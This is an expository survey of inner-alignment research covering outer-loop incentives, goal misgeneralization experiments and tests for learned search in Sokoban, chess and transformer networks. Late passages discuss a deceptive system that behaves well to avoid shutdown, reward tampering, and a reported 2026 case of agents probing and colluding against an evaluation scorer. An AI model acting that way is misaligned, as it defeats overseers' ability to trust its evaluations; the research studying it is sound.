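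Two further experiments distinguished between these explanations. When the outer loop instead maximized total reward over each interval, failures appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. Its estimates did not separate the effect of cooperating now from the benefit of having cooperated before. These failures occurred only when the researchers set up its first move and first memory in a particular way, so Q-learning is less worrying than population-based training.

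These results matter to anyone adding an outer loop to an existing system, because even population-based training used only to tune the learning rate could change the system's behaviour while its loss function stays the same. RL² deliberately gives the agent incentives across episodes by scoring the whole trial, which would also reward it for making later episodes easier if the environment allowed it. XLand's separate validation tasks give some protection, because an agent could not make those tasks easier by failing in training.

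### Context swapping and the recommender simulation

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner gives up some reward now to improve the next step, another learner gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between outer updates, no learner returns to a copy before the next outer update.

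In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it also eliminated the failures in Q-learning. But with only ten learners and an outer update at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers also built a simple simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article to one type of user increases that type's interest in the article's topic. Users also visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. These effects were built into the simulation, so the experiment could show only whether the outer loop increased them.

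Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically leaving a single type after a few hundred steps. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but at low accuracy it produced less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive that population-based training reveals. If so, a test on a weak system could miss the problem.

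Context swapping did not work in this simulation. It had no significant effect on the changes when combined with population-based training, and on its own it mainly made learning harder. The copies began with identical users but drifted apart, so a recommender that had adapted to one audience then faced a different one. Context swapping depends on copies that stay similar and do not affect one another. Real groups of users are unlikely to stay similar, although the simulation is far too crude to predict what a real recommender would do.

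Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding a behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change its users' interests may still change them by accident. But Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the system for keeping people's interests the same, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### What competition selects for

When agents compete to survive or replicate, the researcher may not have written down an objective. Clune warns that a researcher who imitates the harshness of natural evolution could produce an AI with traits such as violence, hatred and deception, because those traits help it survive in its simulated world. The researcher might not intend this or notice that the rules favor those traits. He adds that if ruthless competition produced general AI faster, or people merely believed it did, some organizations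 would have a reason to use it despite the danger.

XLand offers some evidence, because its task selection shifted towards more competitive games and stronger opponents from the third generation onwards. Stooke and colleagues paired 13 versions of the final agent, saved at different points in training, in games designed to test how they behaved towards each other, and ran each pairing in 1,000 worlds.

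In one game, an agent could complete its task with either of two equally convenient spheres, one of which its opponent wanted. Later versions of the agent increasingly chose the other sphere, even though this did not reliably raise their own reward. In a game based on the dilemma called Chicken, each agent could cooperate or try to dominate. Agents became more cooperative during training when they played against copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate very early versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner. Agents that dominated whenever they could get away with it would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

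These results count against the idea that competitive training always makes agents more aggressive. They only weakly test Clune's warning, though, because XLand rewards agents for reaching assigned goals, some of which are cooperative. An agent that loses a game doesn't die, and eliminating a rival has no lasting benefit.

XLand's agents learned to act against other players when it helped them. The final agent would use its gadget to remove a player holding an object relevant to its own goal, whatever that player intended to do with the object. After its extra training, it could also lead another player to a chosen floor. Both behaviours fit Clune's more general point that agents learn whatever ways of treating others their training rewards, though neither is violence or deception in the human sense.

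## Finding out which goal the trained agent has acquired

A high training score does not reveal an agent's goal, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training, as in Hubinger and colleagues' imagined maze with red doors. Researchers have since trained real agents that learn the wrong goal. In this failure, which they call goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

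### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The layout changed from level to level, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, and it generally ignored the coin.

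The goals "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer.

They also looked at the agent's two parts, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the policy had also been aiming for the wall, the agent would have stayed there, but in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong goals, since the critic had learned to value the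 wall and the policy had learned to go right.

Another of their tests resembles the one with the red doors. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in much simpler mazes. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape, and nothing in the training levels indicated that they did.

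### An agent that ignores its own losses

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that is closer to the in-context learners, because it had to work out its task during the episode. It earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which changed every time. In training, a partner sometimes showed the correct order but might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

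Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and losing reward, although it received its past rewards as input and could in principle have noticed the mistake. It did far worse than a random policy. In training, following the partner had never conflicted with visiting the spheres correctly, so the agent had never needed to check its rewards before following.

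When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This is a failure of competence, which is usually less harmful, since an agent that does nothing in this game scores about 0. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the two failures can call for different remedies. Improving an agent's ability to predict the effects of its actions should make it more competent, but an agent with the wrong goal will then pursue that goal more effectively.

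These demonstrations show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often to expect it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail. The agent that follows its partner is an exception because it came from a separate project on learning from others.

### True goals, proxy goals and the mazes that separate them

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked when training can rule out a wrong goal. They distinguished the true goal, which the designers reward, from a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour in most training levels.

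A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return under the true goal that is more than C below the best possible. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, but moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes the maze distinguishing. If walls make the cheese unreachable, the maze is still non-distinguishing, because every policy earns nothing under the true goal.

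Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing and returns scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, but only approximately, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and, under the true goal, loses more than βC in return.

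For example, let the cheese lie away from the corner in 1 of every 1,000 training mazes. A policy that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner is optimal in the other 999. It can lose at most 1 in the remaining maze, so its average loss is at most

(999 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.001.

Training that allows an error of 0.001 can therefore stop at this policy. If the cheese lies elsewhere in every maze after deployment, the same policy may earn no reward. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goals the network and the training algorithm make more likely, which the theorem does not model.

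Now suppose an adversary picks the training levels that give the agent the highest regret, as in PAIRED. It would pick only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the regret of a policy that ignores the cheese can be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible value loses at most ε in deployment, for every mix of levels. The proof has three steps:

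1. The adversary could have picked the deployment mix itself, so the policy's regret in deployment is no higher than its regret against the adversary.
2. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
3. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in deployment.

With ε at 0.001, the policy loses at most 0.001 even if the cheese is never in the corner.

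Step 2 fails if the agent cannot see everything that matters, as in Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for such cases, which adds the unavoidable regret to the permitted loss. The guarantee is therefore weaker for in-context learners, which cannot avoid some regret while they explore.

### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and the proxy is the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

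The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomization, which trains on the fixed mix, with two regret-based methods, ACCEL and a version of prioritized level replay that trains the agent only on replayed levels.

Each regret-based method was run with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus its latest average return there. The exact estimate replaces that highest return with the true maximum, which a program calculates by solving the maze. Few realistic environments would allow this, so the exact estimate indicates what better methods might achieve.

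They tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. Domain randomization needed a share of about 10% to produce the right goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact estimate was the most reliable method and performed well in all three environments at every share above zero.

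A low score on these levels could also come from incompetence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ruled this out by checking that the failing agents did well in ordinary levels and still reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones. They also confirmed that in most cases the regret-based methods replayed distinguishing levels more often than these occurred in the original mix, as intended. These methods increased training time in the two cheese environments from about 40 minutes to 80 on one GPU.

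### Where regret-based training still failed

The first kind of failure occurred because distinguishing levels were rare. Prioritized level replay can only replay levels that have already turned up, so it had fewer distinguishing levels to replay as their share of the original mix fell, and none when the share was zero. ACCEL had the same limitation in the main experiments, because its edits could move walls and the mouse's starting position but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish. When the researchers allowed edits that create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even with none in the original mix.

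The other failure came from the regret estimate. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earns a high return there by chance, and its best return so far is a poor estimate of the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 2.9, the agent's best attempt earned 2.0 and it now averages 1.9. The true regret is 1.0, but the estimate is only 0.1, so the method treats the level as almost mastered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater flexibility let the biased estimates misdirect training more than they did in replay.

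PAIRED's way of estimating regret would not necessarily help, because its second agent could learn to ignore the cheese too.

### What varied tasks can rule out

The guarantee requires that developers can generate levels that expose the proxy, even if they don't know the proxy in advance, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Open-ended training can fail to meet either requirement.

The number of tasks matters less than what differs between them. Researchers built Procgen, which includes CoinRun, to encourage generalization. CoinRun's levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always against the wall. Even varying the relevant feature may not be enough if the variation is small. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, the agent still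 relied on location until the region was quite large.

The missing variation can also be in something that nobody thinks of as part of the task, such as episode length. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. XLand varied its goals, layouts and players on a huge scale, but every episode in the 2021 version lasted 900 steps.

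A generator may also produce levels that would expose a wrong goal and then discard them. A mouse that always ran to the corner would fail in such mazes, so a filter like XLand's could reject them as impossible. The learnability score p(1 − p) has a similar weakness, since it is zero for a level the agent never solves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a protection against wrong goals. Learnability might still help if the agent sometimes found the cheese by accident.

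It is harder to ensure that the reward is correct when a language model writes the tasks, as in OMNI-EPIC. Suppose the code in a few generated mazes mistakenly rewards reaching the dish instead of the cheese. An agent that correctly goes for the cheese has high measured regret in those mazes, so a regret-based method would train it on them more often. Such a method increases training on any level where the agent's behaviour conflicts with the reward, including levels where the reward is wrong.

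One way to find variation missing from training is to ask a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gave a model a description of a maze task. The model's response included a warning that the mouse might learn to go to a fixed location and a suggestion to move the cheese. This was an easy test because researchers had already published that exact failure, so it may have been in the model's training data.

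Developers cannot vary every feature of the world during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before COVID-19 and kept booking restaurants after the pandemic began. An agent could ask for help when it is uncertain in situations that developers cannot generate. CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports that this mostly works but that current methods have substantial weaknesses. An agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal may also not ask for help.

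### Giving the agent its goal in words

Developers can also try to make the goal less ambiguous. A reward of 10 at the end of a CoinRun level is consistent with either reaching the coin or reaching the wall, while the words "get the coin" fit only the first goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Starace (2023) that gives agents natural-language descriptions of their tasks to make them more likely to learn the intended goal.

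The words help only if the agent learns to use them. If every training level came with the instruction "get the coin", an agent that ignored the instruction and ran to the right would earn just as much reward. A network that already understands language might still connect the word with the object, but an untrained network has no such knowledge to draw on. Varying the instruction rewards the agent for using it, because no single fixed goal then earns reward in every task. This may be why the XLand agent coped so well when Stooke and colleagues changed its goal halfway through an episode.

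Agents that take their goal as an input do not always follow it faithfully. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that follows text or video prompts. When prompted with a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a version trained on more data walked to a tree first. Doing a similar task instead can be useful if the requested one is impossible, but otherwise it is a mistake.

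Shah and colleagues found a related problem in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, requesting the value of any unknown and answering once it had all the values. The prompt included ten examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. Here the pattern in the examples outweighed the written instruction. Newer models may well avoid this error, but the instructions and examples given to an in-context learner can still point to different goals.

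### What such agents come to pursue

Developers hope that an agent trained on varied tasks will pursue the goal they state. The XLand agent's response to changed goals and the large effect of moving the coin in 2% of levels both support this. But good behaviour in every generated level cannot confirm it. Shah and colleagues point out that a deceptive system, which behaves well only to avoid being shut down, would behave exactly like the intended one during training. An adversary that measures regret would find none unless it could generate a situation in which the deceptive system saw a chance to act on its own goal.

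Agents may also come to pursue reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its reward signal, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Open-ended training might favor this goal, because varied tasks eliminate proxies such as "go right", but "get a high reward" fits all of them. Regret-based selection offers little protection, because pursuing the task differs from pursuing the reward signal only in levels where the agent can tamper with the signal, and in those levels tampering earns a higher recorded reward.

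However, receiving a reward as an input does not make an agent pursue it, as the agent that followed its partner shows.

The small trained networks fit better with a third view, that agents acquire several drives, which control their behavior in different situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues (2023) specified some of their agents' goals and left others unspecified. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and their choice often couldn't be explained, although subtle features of the environment may have determined it. If agents are like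 this, a developer who tests one in only a few situations may see only some of its drives.

An agent may also have no coherent goal. Langosco and colleagues describe a test for this, which they tried on example paths in a small grid world. The test compares how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some square in the grid with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. For a policy that reliably went to the wrong place, the path was about 8 million times more probable if the agent had a goal. For one that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point, the path was about 20 times more probable if the agent had no goal.

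The test quickly needs too much computation in larger environments, and it would classify a sufficiently consistent set of reflexes as a goal. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal does not require the agent to represent it internally. In these experiments, "goal" means a summary of behaviour that predicts what the agent will do next.

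The evidence from large models is harder to interpret, because developers train them with reinforcement learning in many environments and outsiders seldom know what those environments reward. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how an evaluation's automated scorer worked, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. This is some evidence for a goal connected to reward, and it comes from systems far more capable than the maze agents.

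An agent might also study the scorer for other reasons. It might believe that its assigned task is to pass the evaluation. Or it might have no interest in the score itself but have a habit of finding out how its work is checked, because doing so often helped it in training. Developers could begin to distinguish these explanations by giving similar agents tasks that nobody scores, making this clear to them, and checking whether they still look for a scorer.

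## Testing whether a trained network searches internally

The experiments on wrong goals judged agents by their behaviour, but behaviour rarely shows whether a network is a mesa-optimizer. A network that adapts quickly to a new task may be searching, looking up an action that fits the evidence so far, or following rules of thumb.

In a bandit with 20 pulls and two arms that each pay either 1 or 0, the best next pull depends only on how often each arm has paid and failed so far. Only 8,855 combinations of these four counts can occur before the last pull, so an agent could play optimally by looking up each pull in a table with that many entries, without comparing any plans. Someone would have to work out the entries, but for a trained network the outer loop does this.

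Researchers use four main kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Give the network more time before it acts. If it then does better on the same input, it may be refining a plan.
2. Decode a plan from the network's activations with a probe, a small model trained to predict something such as the agent's future moves.
3. Change the decoded plan inside the network and check whether the actions change to match. This matters because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.
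4. Reverse-engineer the weights to find out how the network builds plans and chooses between them.

### Comparing a network's memory with a Bayesian agent's

Mikulik and colleagues trained networks that behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents, and compared the internal states of the two. They gave both the same inputs and trained a small translator network to convert one's internal state into the other's. They then measured how far the translated state was from the real one, and how much the output changed when computed from the translated state. If both errors are small, one system can simulate the other.

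The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks well, but the networks simulated the agents less accurately, probably because the networks' memories contained unnecessary detail.

Even untrained bandit networks had low state errors. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every input history its own memory state, so a translator can recover the counts even though the network has not learned to use them. Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the counts unless researchers also compare it with an untrained network or check its outputs.

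These networks learn, but the results provide no evidence that they are mesa-optimizers. The counts summarize evidence about the task rather than represent an objective, and the comparison doesn't show how a network gets from the counts to an action. The Bayes-optimal bandit agent pulled the arm with the higher Gittins index, using indices calculated in advance. A network that did the same would be searching only under a very loose reading of the definition.

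### Thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better place to look for search because one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They built in no model of the game and no planning algorithm, although the network's design suits the puzzle. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and in the main version three layers each run three times before every move.

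After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of the test levels, while a network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. Making the trained network wait up to ten steps at the start of each level improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but waiting did not help a simpler recurrent network.

Guez and colleagues define planning by its effects, and they ask whether we should refuse to call a network a planner if it imitates one almost perfectly. Their definition is reasonable for measuring ability, but it cannot identify a mesa-optimizer. Extra time could also help a network that doesn't search. Much of the information in their network travels between neighboring squares, so even simple reactive rules might need several steps to respond to a distant wall.

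Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and studied why waiting helps it. In levels that the network solved only when given six extra steps, it placed its first box about four steps too early without them. It also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The network seems to have learned in training to delay until it has done enough computation.

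### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network of the same design. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network itself had computed this information.

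The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In Bush and colleagues' examples, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. Over 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate at predicting what the agent later did.

The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. To make the network choose the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The agent solved 90% to 99% of its levels by the long route, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. For boxes, the success rate was 56% to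 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The network therefore uses these plans when it acts.

These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on difficult standard levels, with a more precise way of changing the activations. The decoding score in the table is an F1 score out of 100, which penalizes both missed and false predictions. The average column gives the share of changes that altered the action as intended. The best-case column counts a success if any of the alternative directions worked.

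| What the probe predicts | Decoding score | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe performed slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but changing the activations it read hardly affected the agent. The plan seems to consist mainly of box movements, which the probe could often predict 50 steps ahead.

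A stored plan does not show that the network compared it with others. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing plans. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

### The planning circuit

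A year later, members of the same group reached a different conclusion by studying the weights directly. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers that matches the board. They identified 59 as path channels. In a path channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move right from there. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

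1. It activates short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
4. If two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

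Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 random path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network then solved a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They also found the main mechanisms in four other training runs.

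Directly editing the agent's path channels changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe, so part of the earlier failure came from the probe. Similarly, the missing plan values may be represented in a form that researchers did not look for.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) claim that this network is an agentic mesa-optimizer. The evidence for search is good, because partial paths exist side by side, compete, and disappear when they fail. The evidence for an objective is weaker. The researchers interpret the strength of a path's activation as a kind of value, positive near targets and negative near obstacles.

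This value differs from the outer objective, which subtracts 0.1 points per step. The path channels do not encode a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path because it connects first. If paths grew by one square from each end per round, a path of six squares would connect after three rounds and one of ten squares after five. The researchers used this insight to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

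That is a small, harmless gap between an outer and an inner objective in a real network. However, the same numbers encode both the network's value and its route, so there is no separate goal that a developer could replace. The interventions changed where boxes went and how far paths could extend, but they did not give the network a goal other than putting boxes on targets. The network is a mesa-optimizer if a value spread across the board counts as an explicitly represented objective, which is debatable under the 2019 definition.

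### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters and runs many rounds of computation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 109 million parameters from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search program. The researchers removed that program to study how the network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

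The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, they examined three successive moves: the player's winning move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The network stores information separately for each square, so they could replace its activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position in which a different move was best.

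Replacing the layer 10 activations on the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

The researchers found part of the route this information takes. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions, and one head often moved it from the later move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together.

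This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its current one, at least in puzzles selected to require it. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the winning move. The main experiments follow only the best line of play, so they do not show that the network compares it with other lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

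*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the chess network "forgets" and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in the network's final choice. None of these experiments finds a representation of an objective, such as winning, that researchers could read or replace, so the network meets at most part of the definition.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Other researchers look for a learning algorithm that the network acquired in training, rather than a plan. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that a transformer can adapt to examples in its input by running gradient descent in its activations.

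Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow the rule y = wx, and the transformer has to predict y for a new x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

w = α Σ xᵢyᵢ,

where α is the step size. The prediction is then α Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum by multiplying the new x by each xᵢ and using the results to weight the yᵢ.

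With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3, but the right answer is 6. A second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. More layers could carry out more steps and get closer to 6.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues extend the hypothesis to transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence. They call the process mesa-optimization, because nobody programmed the inner algorithm or its loss. They show that simplified transformers can in theory minimize such a loss, but this result does not show that training will produce transformers that do.

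If the hypothesis is right, the network runs an optimization process with a definite loss, which fits part of the 2019 definition. But each step adjusts one solution instead of comparing several, and a layer can take that step without representing the loss separately. The loss also covers only prediction errors, and Taufeeque and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that this is not agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues point out that such studies use models that were trained for research, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve.

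*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) take up the harder case of models trained for general use. One possible check is to shuffle the examples in the prompt. A single gradient step over all of them gives the same result in any order, so a language model whose answer changes is not carrying out exactly that procedure. Researchers who compare a model's activations with the effects of real gradient descent also need an untrained model as a control, for the same reason as in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit experiments.

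### Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it may represent a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning if the representation both causes the later word and shapes the text before it (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). For example, a model that has represented "accountant" should write "an" instead of "a" before it.

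In a study of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, planning ability on simple tasks increased with size. The models that planned had internal features that represented a later word and caused them to write "an" before it. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about the future that a probe can decode from the places in the network where changing that information affects the output. The Sokoban probes for the next box and target suggest that a model could contain such information even if changing it had no effect on the output anywhere in the network.

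These results are evidence for short-range planning, which requires much less than mesa-optimization. A model can prepare for one word without comparing it with other words or scoring it against an objective. The largest model in the Qwen-3 experiments is small by current standards, so its limits may not apply to the leading systems. Those systems can also write out several options and choose between them before they answer. A test of the activations behind a single word would miss a search spread over pages of text.

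### Whether search is the right criterion

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes mesa-search from mesa-control. A mesa-searcher generates options and selects those that score well. A mesa-controller steers towards an outcome without comparing options, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm by switching the heating on and off.

A controller can have the wrong goal too. In the mazes with keys and chests, a small network could collect too many keys by always heading for the nearest one. Tests for heavy internal computation would miss this network, and it might not benefit from extra thinking time. Other alignment researchers add that the 2019 definition may exclude people, the most familiar example of capable agents with their own goals, because no part of the brain seems to store an explicit objective that the rest maximizes.

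Search still matters because it can produce plans that training never rewarded. A controller that learned to turn towards keys may be harmless behind a locked door, but a searcher with the same goal might find a way to open the door. In practice the two differ in degree, since a controller with enough learned responses could also handle many new situations.

Search might also make a system easier to correct. If a network consisted of a general search procedure and a separate goal, developers could in principle replace the goal and keep the procedure. But a network might use search only to pursue subgoals that other parts of it set. Replacing one subgoal would then do little, and the developers would need to understand the parts that choose the subgoals. Those parts may not use search.

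## Estimating how likely learned optimization is when nobody asks for it

The chess and Sokoban experiments show that particular networks plan, but not how often ordinary training produces such networks. Hubinger and colleagues tried to estimate this in 2019 from the properties of the tasks and the outer loop. They argued from theory, but later experiments let us check several of the conditions they proposed.

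### Why varied tasks might favor a learner

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Finding the good arm among ten candidates, as in Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The outer loop can do this narrowing in advance by tuning the network, or the network can do it when it runs on the task.

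Suppose the outer loop can spend P bits in total, and the environment contains N tasks that each need a completely different policy. Let f(x) be the cost of finding a network that can do x bits of optimization by itself on each task. The outer loop spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning and has to divide them among all N tasks. Each task therefore gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that the outer loop picks the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

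The 2019 paper does not specify f, so these figures are only an illustration. If f(x) = x² and P = 100, the total is largest where 1 − 2x/N = 0, which gives x = N/2, up to the budget's limit of x = 10.

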